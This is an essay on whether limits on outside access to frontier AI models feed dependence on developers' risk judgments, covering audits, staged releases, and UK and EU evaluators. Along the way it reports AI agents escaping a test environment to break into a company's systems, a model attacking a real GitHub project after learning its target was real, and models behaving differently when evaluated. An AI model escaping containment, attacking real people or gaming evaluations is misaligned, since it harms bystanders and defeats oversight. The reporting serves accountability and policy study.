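# Self-reinforcing dependence on leading AI developers for judging AI risk

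## How restricting access can produce the deference it relies on

A few leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They sometimes keep a new model from the public because they think it is dangerous, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. People exempt from the public restrictions (insiders) can then learn things about the model that other governments, academics and independent evaluators (outsiders) cannot. If outsiders respond by taking the developer's word, and their ignorance later becomes a reason to keep excluding them, the restriction has helped produce the deference it relies on. Whether this happens in a given case is a fairly hard empirical question.

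A developer might announce that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks and is too dangerous to share. An official in a country without access would then have to advise a minister on whether to warn banks and hospitals, whether to ask for access, and whether to support the restriction in public, all without being able to test the model. She might also have heard that the announcement is a publicity stunt, which is how some people saw the Mythos release, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary from a London defence think tank. Even those who get access may lose it. RUSI reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company ended up cutting off every customer.

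### The loop as four claims

Anyone who says that there is a loop here is making four claims at once:

1. A developer, or its home government, restricts access to a model.
2. The restriction makes outsiders worse at judging the model's capabilities and risks than they would otherwise be.
3. Somebody gives the outsiders' weakness as a reason to restrict access further, or as a reason for outsiders to defer.
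4. Because outsiders defer, nobody effectively challenges the restriction.

All four have to hold, and they need different evidence. A release note or a government order is enough to establish an access gap, a difference between what insiders and outsiders may do with the model. Showing that the access gap has caused an expertise gap, a difference in how well the two groups can judge, requires some idea of what outsiders would have known if they had had access to the model.

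The loop requires someone to argue that outsiders do not understand these systems well enough and should leave the matter to people who do. A developer that warns of criminals using its model against hospitals has not made this argument, because the warning is about the model and criminals, not the official's competence. The argument doesn't have to come from the developer. The official's own advisers can make it by recommending the company's position on the grounds that the ministry has no way to form a view.

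In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) call for research into who should get what kind of access. They name two possible harms of excessive caution that are relevant to the loop: decisions about advanced AI could end up in few hands, and safety researchers could lose time they will need before more dangerous models arrive. They point out that openness can also leave decision-makers ignorant, since nobody can monitor how people use a model once anyone can download it. They present all of this as possibility, and say that work in the field has often reasoned from theoretical risks and benefits because it lacked data.

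### Why relying on experts is normally reasonable

Epistemic dependence means relying on someone else's word because one cannot check the matter oneself. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this is not a fault in itself. Suppose that A has evidence for some proposition *p* and B has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. B's reasons support the claim that A has done the necessary inquiry, but they don't count toward *p* itself, since the case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A has looked into it. A chain of such appeals is sound only if it ends in someone who holds the actual evidence.

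Hardwig thinks someone can rationally believe an expert's findings without having done the inquiry, even if they might never be able to learn how to do it, cannot assess the findings and may not understand them. A complex culture holds more knowledge than one person can acquire, so if only first-hand evidence made a belief rational, people would become less rational as that knowledge grew. Someone who insists on working everything out alone ends up with crude and untested beliefs. Asking a second expert about the first is sensible, but it means depending on the second expert too.

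Hardwig allows that a layman may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, or who is lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. He adds that bias matters less between peers, who will discover it because they can test arguments that a layman can only accept. A layman's trust in one expert therefore depends on other experts who could catch that expert cheating. A developer with exclusive access to a model has fewer such peers. Its claims may be true, but an official who defers to it has less of the protection that makes it reasonable to defer to a cardiologist.

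Hardwig also limits the argument to propositions for which there is evidence. This includes whether a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, but at most partly includes who should be allowed to use the model. That decision depends on who would bear the harm, who would lose the benefit and how much risk is tolerable, and expertise in neural networks does not make anyone an authority on those things. Deference about facts therefore needs a separate justification from deference about decisions. The claim that a model is "too dangerous to share" combines a report of what the model can do with a judgment about how much danger is too much, and the official can believe the report while contesting the judgment.

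Political theorists ask whether the people bound by a decision can follow the reasons for it and have some way to object. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applied these and other questions to six arrangements for governing AI. Leading developers' voluntary safety commitments failed on both counts, since the developers define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. The ratings are one analyst's, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses. Whatever the ratings, people can still ask who put a developer in charge of a model, even if the developer is right about it.

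### Information, skill and standing

When people say that outsiders cannot judge, they may mean that outsiders lack information, or skill, or standing.

Information here means what a person could learn from the model itself, its logs and the developer's internal tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, so more skill would not have helped them much in assessing it. OpenAI could also strike any non-public information from their report.

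Skill is the ability to use information once one has it. In an example Hardwig borrows from Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, a layman given free use of an observatory would not know how to work the instruments and might well break them. If he did get a result that contradicted the astronomers, he could rightly assume that the mistake was his. A ministry with full access to a model's internals, but no staff who have worked with model internals before, is in much the same position.

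Disclosure gives reviewers more information but doesn't make them more skilled. Rost contrasts COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use in sentencing, with recent AI models. COMPAS is opaque because its workings are a trade secret, and any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the vendor had to disclose them. Recent AI models can detect an evaluation and behave differently during it, and full access to their weights and training logs does not solve that problem, which presumably affects insiders too. If so, the gap in expertise between insiders and outsiders may be narrower than the gap in access suggests, because insiders are partly guessing as well.

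Standing is the right to have a question answered or an objection addressed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has received some of them before release, but Rost notes that it does so at the developers' discretion and can neither compel disclosure nor block a release. The EU's AI Office has more formal power, since the EU AI Act allows it to request information and carry out evaluations. RUSI asks of any system of tiered access who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded from a tier. An official whose country has neither such an institute nor such a law may read every published document and form a sound objection that nobody is obliged to answer.

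Restricting access deprives people of information immediately but erodes their skill slowly, because they learn to test models by testing them. It may not affect their standing at all, unless someone treats ignorance as a disqualification. Refusing people information because they lack skill is a particular concern, since they would use that information to practise.

### Kinds of access

An official who asks for access should say which kind.

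Black-box access allows auditors only to submit queries and see the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an auditor needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers rely on hunches about which ones matter, and that the method is unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

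White-box access also lets evaluators examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values the model computes as it runs), and train the model further. They can then look for dormant capabilities that questioning alone would miss. Grey-box access gives them only some of the internals. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which an evaluator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

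Structured access concerns the terms of access rather than its depth. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, defined it as giving users a tool without enough information to rebuild or modify it. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could use over the internet while OpenAI kept the model itself. Shevlane argued that this need not concentrate power in technology companies, since governments could regulate access decisions or other bodies could make them. In RUSI's 2026 description, however, developers still set the terms ad hoc.

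Safeguard-reduced access means using a version of the model with its refusals and filters reduced. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists two forms. One is a "helpful-only" model, which has not had the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The other is the option to switch off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. Both still count as black-box access because the evaluator cannot see the model's internals. This kind of access may matter most for the official's problem, because someone who tests the public version and meets refusals has measured the safeguards and learned little about what the model could do without them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use the helpful-only model to help with an attack.

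Outside evaluators' access to a model can be too short to be of much use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Restricting a model on grounds of danger goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concerns that people might use the model for misleading news, impersonation and spam. The company published a much smaller version, called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

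In May, OpenAI moved from withholding GPT-2 to a "staged release" of successively larger versions, MIT Technology Review later recounted. OpenAI said it wanted to "give people time to assess the properties of these models". By August, four institutions (Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin) were studying the unreleased full model, and OpenAI said their findings would feed into its release decision. Cornell's researchers had already found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November, it released the full model, including the weights.

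Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, treats the episode as a "knowledge-control regime". This is Stephen Hilgartner's term for an arrangement that sets people's rights and duties over a piece of knowledge. Such a regime can spread knowledge as well as restrict it, and the staged release did both. For a time, the only outsiders who could examine the full model were partners OpenAI had picked. But OpenAI restricted access to prevent misuse, not because it considered outsiders incompetent. It also asked outsiders for their findings and ended the restriction within nine months. Judged by the four claims above, the restriction therefore did not create a self-reinforcing loop.

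It also happened under easy conditions, since several groups could build the system themselves. RUSI sees the 2026 restrictions as a consolidation of the same practice, with a new element. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for developers to voluntarily give the government a preview of certain models before any other organisation or country sees them. The threshold that determines which models are covered is classified, so officials abroad are not allowed to read it and cannot dispute it.

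### What ordinary specialisation would look like

Outsiders may know less than insiders simply because people divide their labour. Hardwig's main example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, and the group that analysed a third of the data spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper, so they all depend on one another even though nobody has restricted their access.

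Outsiders with generous access might judge AI risk no better than outsiders without it, which would suggest that something else is holding them back. Simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Data and computing power did more than deeper access to improve an estimate of a model's bias between two groups. Access was decisive for a different task, catching a developer that passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. These experiments show that the value of access can depend on the task, but they used small classifiers rather than leading models, so they don't settle how much access matters for judging dangerous capabilities. Still, where an institute is short of computers or staff, more access would change little.

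The reasons people give for a restriction could also be evidence against a loop. If a developer keeps out skilled and unskilled outsiders alike, and argues only from what criminals might do, then its argument doesn't depend on the expertise gap. If outsiders keep objecting afterwards, and the restriction changes when they object or ends when the reason for it no longer applies, that also suggests deference isn't keeping it in place.

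William Bugg, one of the 99 physicists, told Hardwig that he expected another group to come up with a considerably better technique within three years. Even as an insider, he assumed that people outside his team would soon be able to improve on its result. If an official can find outsiders in that position for an AI model, her reliance on the developer probably reflects ordinary specialisation. If there are none, and the developer decides whether there ever will be, she has good reason to check whether the dependence is reinforcing itself.

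## Finding out whether restricted access caused the gap in expertise

An official may find that nobody in her country can assess a restricted model as well as its developer can. That gap might have existed before the restriction, and it might remain after the restriction ends. To find out whether the restriction caused the gap, she can ask what her country's experts would know if the developer gave them access and nothing else changed. If they would know about as much as they do now, the gap has another cause.

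Some comparisons come close to an experiment on whether restricted access caused the gap. According to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, the agency, ENISA, had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, for part of 2026 but not to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which it began testing in September. ENISA's staff, budget and methods were presumably much the same for both companies' models. If it could tell EU governments a lot more about OpenAI's models then than about Mythos 5, low salaries would be a poor explanation for the gap in expertise. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and the two companies may have offered different kinds of access.

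The answer also depends on how long the experts have. A team that gets access this week will learn a little from it, but may learn much more after three years of practice. Access can also change who is on the team. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers recruits "pre-release access to multiple frontier models" on its careers page. A strict reading of "nothing else changed" leaves out people who would join because of the access, so the official should ask the question once for the next few months and again for the next few years.

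### Rival explanations

Evaluators may have access to a model but too little computing power to test it properly. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests may underestimate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI often gets models before release, so its warning is mainly about money. An evaluator can separate the effect of budget from that of access by repeating a test with the same access and a larger budget. If the model does much better, the first test missed some of its ability because the budget was too small. Evaluators can also be checked on open-weight models, which anyone can download. An institute that learns little from those probably lacks something besides access.

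Tests have other costs too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

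Staffing problems are easier to date. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in autumn 2025 the office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Anthropic announced its restriction on Mythos in April 2026, so it can't have caused those vacancies, though earlier restrictions might have made the jobs less attractive. The best evidence would come from candidates who turned the jobs down, because choosing a higher salary elsewhere suggests a different cause than seeing no point in evaluating models they couldn't use.

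If the science of evaluation is too immature to answer a question, people with access to the model should be unable to answer it too. AISI's work on Mythos shows how limited access and immature science can each explain part of a gap in expertise. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that AISI tested the model in April 2026 and found a significant advance over earlier ones. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had only talked to Anthropic about the model, so it had to take the company's word, or AISI's, for that advance. But even with direct access, AISI couldn't say with certainty whether Mythos could successfully attack well-defended systems, which is what a minister responsible for banks and hospitals would most want to know.

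Often several things are missing at once. Suppose an institute has neither access to a model nor the computers to test it. Giving it only one of these would change almost nothing, so by the test above neither the restriction nor the lack of computers would count as the cause, which can't be right. The official should also ask what her experts would know if they had the computers and the staff but still no access. If they would still not know much, the restriction matters even though lifting it alone would not be enough.

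### What researchers gave up in 2023

The most direct early evidence comes from researchers who said what they would have done with better access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed 12 AI researchers and analysed 66 safety papers published since 2020. The study addressed nearly the right question, although it is now dated, as the leading models at the time included GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

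Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, compared with 1 of the 18 academic papers. Of the other 17 academic papers, ten used open-source models, five used a developer's API (an interface through which programs send queries to a model) and two used a mixture. None of the 19 papers on alignment, which here means making models more honest, more helpful and less toxic, relied on an API. This fits the idea that APIs did not allow the retraining such work often needs. The counts also reflect how Bucknall and Trager built their sample. They began with publications from five AI companies and research organisations, then added papers that cited those publications.

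The interviews give more evidence about causes. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that whether they did a project at all could depend on access to suitable models. One said of their laboratory that there were "certainly entire projects that we might have done" with access. Several wanted to study abilities that appear only in the largest models. One gave the example of telling a model that *x* stands for a certain word and then continuing the conversation using *x*. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models whose internals academics could examine did it less well, and the interviewee wondered whether it was worth studying how a model does something it can barely do.

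Eight interviewees complained that developers gave too little information about their models. Bucknall and Trager cite a case in which an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had not had that training. The author could query the model as much as they liked, but published a wrong explanation because they lacked information about its training that the developer had.

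Some of the same interviews support the rival explanations. A doctoral student said that running enough queries for statistically significant results could get expensive. Another interviewee needed to retrain a large model but could not use an open one because of the cost and complexity. Research into models' inner workings was so early that much of it used tiny models, some with a single layer, so lack of access to large models was not yet holding it back. Researchers who evaluated models by their behaviour could still do a lot through ordinary queries.

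Restricted access stopped some research in 2023, if the interviewees are right about what they would have done. There were only 12 of them, and they had an interest in asking for more access, but researchers are in a good position to know why they dropped their own projects. We can't tell from the study how much better outsiders would have become at judging risk, because nobody knows what the dropped projects would have found.

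### Short tests and shared connections in 2026

By 2026 outside evaluators were regularly testing new models, but on terms that the developers set. In July some of them told Axios that they now got days rather than weeks with a model before its release. They often had to share a single connection with other testers, and the developer capped the number of queries. They reached the cap quickly and could not run large or thorough tests in time. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, thought that the tests were short and the connections limited because the arrangement was voluntary. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said of the companies.

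A cap on queries can look like a shortage of computing power, and it may be one, since developers have a limited number of chips. An evaluator can test whether its own budget is the problem by offering to pay for more queries. If the developer raises the cap in return, the budget was the problem, and if not, the developer is restricting access, whatever its reason.

Evaluators may also be unsure which model they have tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists complaints that developers update a model during an evaluation, which can invalidate earlier results, or switch to a weaker or compressed version without telling anyone when their systems are busy. Some connection faults appear only after a test has run for hours. Evaluators with a month could notice such problems and start again, but with three days they may have to report the results they have.

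The errors can go in either direction. AISI warned that tests run with few resources can underestimate a model's capabilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can also overestimate dangerous capabilities, and that more time, resources and context would let them repeat tests and catch such mistakes. They add that if outsiders could see a developer's own results and methods, they might find blind spots in them. Evaluators with little access may therefore be too relaxed about a model or too alarmed, and an official has no simple way to correct for this.

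### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Restrictions can also weaken the tools outsiders use for their own research. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the general public. As a safeguard, when someone asked about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or tried to use Fable's answers to train another model, a weaker model called Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

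Anthropic described a further safeguard in Fable 5's 319-page system card, a document about the model's testing and safety, but left it out of the launch announcement. If a user asked for help developing leading language models, Fable 5 would give a worse answer without the user knowing. Anthropic's examples of such requests included designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many machines. To weaken the answers, the company could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it ran, or use a lightly retrained version.

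*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post by a safety researcher, quotes the passage in full. Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to ignore the ban. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

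Objections came within hours, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. The post's author reported that, of the many friends in safety research they had spoken to, almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and that these friends were "extremely hesitant to use Fable". Much of their work, such as training models to be safer or studying how they work inside, is close to ordinary model development. The author also worried that users could not report mistaken triggers they never saw, and that Anthropic could later widen the safeguard without outsiders noticing.

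Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best model in the world for his own work. He asked why Anthropic hadn't switched these requests to a weaker model, as it did for the other topics. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, raised the objection most relevant to expertise. He said Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening the help that others got from it, which would increase the imbalance between them. Goldman (2026) collected his and other reactions for *Fortune* in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

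Anthropic backed down almost at once, and a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." By 11 June the company had promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 from that week on, according to a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). In the statement, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and ship sooner with very few mistaken triggers. The restriction on model development stayed in place. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

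The evidence that any of this slowed outside research consists of researchers' own statements, most of them from the first day or two. These show that people became wary, but not that their research slowed. Some may have gone back to an older model for a few days and lost very little. One reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* said that Fable had passed him to Opus 4.8 while he was checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, but he still thought the quality of the work was high.

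The 0.03% figure is also inconclusive, because it was Anthropic's own estimate and covered all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with AI research. The share could have been far higher among people who study how models learn. Now that the switch to Opus 4.8 is visible, an outside laboratory could measure its effect by recording how many requests trigger the switch and timing the same research tasks on both models. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this reliably while the safeguard was hidden, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary bad one.

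That may have been the more serious problem for judging risk. Suppose an outside evaluator had tested in those first days whether Fable 5 could help build new AI systems. The safeguard might well have activated, and the evaluator would then have reported a less capable model than the one Anthropic's staff were using. The restriction would have directly caused this gap in expertise, and more computing power or better-paid staff would not have closed it.

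### The UK's institute and the EU's AI Office

In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Mythos but the EU's regulators had not. The two bodies also differ on almost every factor in the rival explanations. The table draws on AISI's account of its resources, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), and a reply to a member of the European Parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

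| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | £100 million to begin with; £66 million a year in 2026 | €46.5 million | Transformer; AI Security Institute |
| Staff | About 250 in August 2025, of whom about 90 technical; over 100 technical in 2026 | Over 140 in 2026, of whom over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds | Transformer; AI Security Institute; Pisonero Hernández |
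| Pay | Base salary plus a "technical talent allowance" | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 job advertisements, with low tax | AI Security Institute; Transformer |
| Who can apply | Almost all nationalities, for technical jobs | EU citizens only | AI Security Institute; European Commission |

The funding figures cover different periods, so their ratio means little. The staff totals are also hard to compare, because the AI Office has well over 100 legal responsibilities and many of its people work on things other than advanced models. But the gap in technical staff is large, and both bodies are far behind industry, where technical workers at top companies can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer. Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, and some candidates have taken other jobs while waiting.

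The AI Office's two units for enforcing the rules on AI have 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across them in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The new contracts last one year at first and depend on the EU's budget. Even if the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the units would have about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports.

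The Decoder argued that Europe lacked access because it had no body that could deal with developers on the same technical level. It attributed AISI's access to the institute's safety tests and the well-known researchers it had hired. If this is right, a lack of expertise led to a lack of access, which is the reverse of the loop's second claim. Both can be true. A country with few experts may get less access, and then train fewer experts because of it. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU AI Act, gave a different explanation. She said that Anthropic's binding duties under EU law did not apply because the company had not put Mythos on the European market.

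In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became AISI. That June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early or priority access to their models. The taskforce had hardly any technical staff at the time, so the UK did not win the promise through experts it already employed. However, a promise of access is not the same as actual access, and the staff who came later may well explain why developers kept giving AISI access. This suggests that officials in a smaller country do not need to have a team before asking for access, although their country may lack the UK's political weight.

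Money and staff don't guarantee access, either. When ENISA received Mythos 5 in September 2026, neither it nor AISI had the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which cites an unnamed source for AISI's exclusion. AISI had not become less competent, so a lack of staff is a poor explanation for what AISI doesn't know about Mythos 5.1.

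ENISA's delay had several causes. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in late May, but the company and Brussels then had to negotiate the conditions. In June, the US government's ban on access by foreigners complicated the plans further. The government had lifted the ban by early July, but the talks were still going on and ENISA had not yet tested the model, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026). Dating ENISA's access from the offer would therefore wrongly suggest that it had had the model since late May and learned nothing from it.

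The AI Office's legal powers over developers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. These powers make the counterfactual test easier to apply in Europe. If the AI Office gets the information it asks for over the next few years and still can't assess the models, the cause will have to be a lack of staff or computing power, or the state of the science.

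### What developers know and what nobody knows

An official who has set aside money and staff still has to distinguish what developers haven't told her from what they don't know themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, treats gaps in scientific understanding and "information asymmetries" between developers and everyone else as separate problems. It notes that policymakers would still face the information asymmetries even if researchers closed the scientific gaps.

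Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. They often keep this information private, sometimes for good reasons such as security or protecting trade secrets. The data matter for judging risk because removing certain material before training can prevent a model from learning about biological threats, and an outsider who doesn't know what the developer removed has to guess. Leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than the public ones, so what an outsider learns from the best public model may not apply to them.

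Bengio and colleagues also put the cost of building models under this heading. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and if costs keep rising about 3.5-fold a year, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Independent researchers can't afford to repeat the work to check whether a developer's technical choices were sound. By the counterfactual test, though, this is mostly a shortage of money and computers, because a university couldn't carry out a developer's complete training method even if the developer published it.

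Other questions have no known answer. Researchers often can't trace why a model gave a particular output, and they can't give a firm numerical assurance that it will avoid a given harmful behaviour. Good test results can also hide a problem. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. A developer could have shared all of those scores with the official without either of them learning of the problem.

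Someone deciding whether to defer to a developer on a question can ask whether it knows the answer, and how it knows. If the developer says it has the answer but can't share it, the gap comes from restricted access. If its staff admit they can't tell, deferring to them on that question is of very little use. More access would then help only if outsiders used it to find the answer before the developer did, which they may be able to do.

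Some of what an official needs to know concerns developers' decisions, not secret measurements or open scientific problems. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. An official can ask about them without access to the model. For example, if a developer says that it stopped looking for dangerous capabilities after two weeks, she can ask why it didn't continue for a third.

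## Finding out whether the gap is used to justify more restriction

The loop exists only if someone cites outsiders' ignorance as a reason to keep them out or make them defer. A restriction can leave outsiders much worse at judging a model without anyone doing this. An official can check for this justification more easily than for the cause of the gap, because people who restrict a model usually say why.

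### Sorting the reasons

A researcher can start by listing every decision to restrict, widen or restore access to the model, with its date, who made it and the reason they gave at the time. Most reasons concern the danger of misuse, the developer's commercial interest, a state's interest or outsiders' lack of competence. Only the last would make the dependence self-reinforcing, because restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to become competent.

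An argument about misuse can look like one about competence, since both may be phrased as "we can't let just anyone have this". One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the outsiders became as skilled as the developer's own staff. An objection about competence would then disappear, but one about misuse would remain and might get stronger, because skilled criminals do more damage than clumsy ones.

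Security requirements are harder to classify. A developer may refuse to give an agency access to a model because it doubts that the agency could protect the model from spies. This doubt is about the agency's ability to guard a model, which has little to do with its ability to evaluate one, so it probably belongs under misuse. Still, an agency that has never held a restricted model has had little practice at guarding one. Refusing it access could therefore create a smaller loop, in which the agency doesn't get the practice that would reduce the developer's doubt.

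The official should list the reasons a developer gave in one column and the reasons journalists or critics attribute to it in another. If nobody gave a reason, she should write that down instead of guessing. Because people sometimes hide their real reasons, she should also note what changed shortly before access widened. If an agency gets access after securing its computers, the developer was probably worried about security. If it gets access after hiring evaluators, the developer may have thought the agency incompetent.

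Anthropic's Mythos-class models are a good test case for this because Anthropic and the US government repeatedly changed the terms of access between April and December 2026.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

In early April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the members of a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides the company: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations also got the model, but The Decoder noted that Anthropic didn't name them.

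Anthropic's stated reason was the risk of misuse, and that argument does not depend on how well outsiders understand AI. In its launch announcement, Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Glasswing was meant to let defenders find the flaws first.

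The choice of partners fits the stated reason. Anthropic described the 40 unnamed organisations as ones that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". JPMorganChase, a bank, was a useful partner because criminals would like to break into its systems, whether or not its staff can judge AI risk. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic chose Google and Microsoft for their infrastructure or their skill, because they have plenty of both. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to work with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because it sells its models through their cloud services.

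According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, mainly US organisations had access at first. The criterion doesn't explain this, because European banks and power companies also run infrastructure that many people depend on. Anthropic's announcement gave no reason for leaving them until later.

The UK's AISI got access without running any such infrastructure, and it published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had already acted on its findings, according to The Decoder. Politico contacted officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI said it had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given the agency some insight into how the model worked.

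AISI's report gave the other agencies better evidence than Anthropic's own word, although they couldn't repeat the tests or choose different ones. A developer that wanted to keep outsiders ignorant would be unlikely to give its model to an institute that publishes results. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published embarrassing findings about a July test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model carried on even after learning that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

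### The order and the directive of June 2026

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, and that the new members would have to meet its security requirements. The original partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported that Anthropic had also begun to let partners share their findings with regulators and the media, which gave people without access to the model a little more information.

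The White House issued its executive order on government previews, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", the same day. RUSI sees the order as a move to treat access as a matter of national security, which would make it subject to state interest. The order's threshold for choosing models is classified, so nobody abroad can tell whether it is based on, say, a score on a hacking test or a model's lead over Chinese ones. There may be a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing the threshold could reveal to adversaries which abilities worry the US most, but the official still has to record the criterion as unknown.

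Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the directive to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI reports that the government gave two justifications, a concern for technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" and a suspected flaw in the safeguards that adversaries might exploit. The government therefore appealed to both state interest and the risk of misuse.

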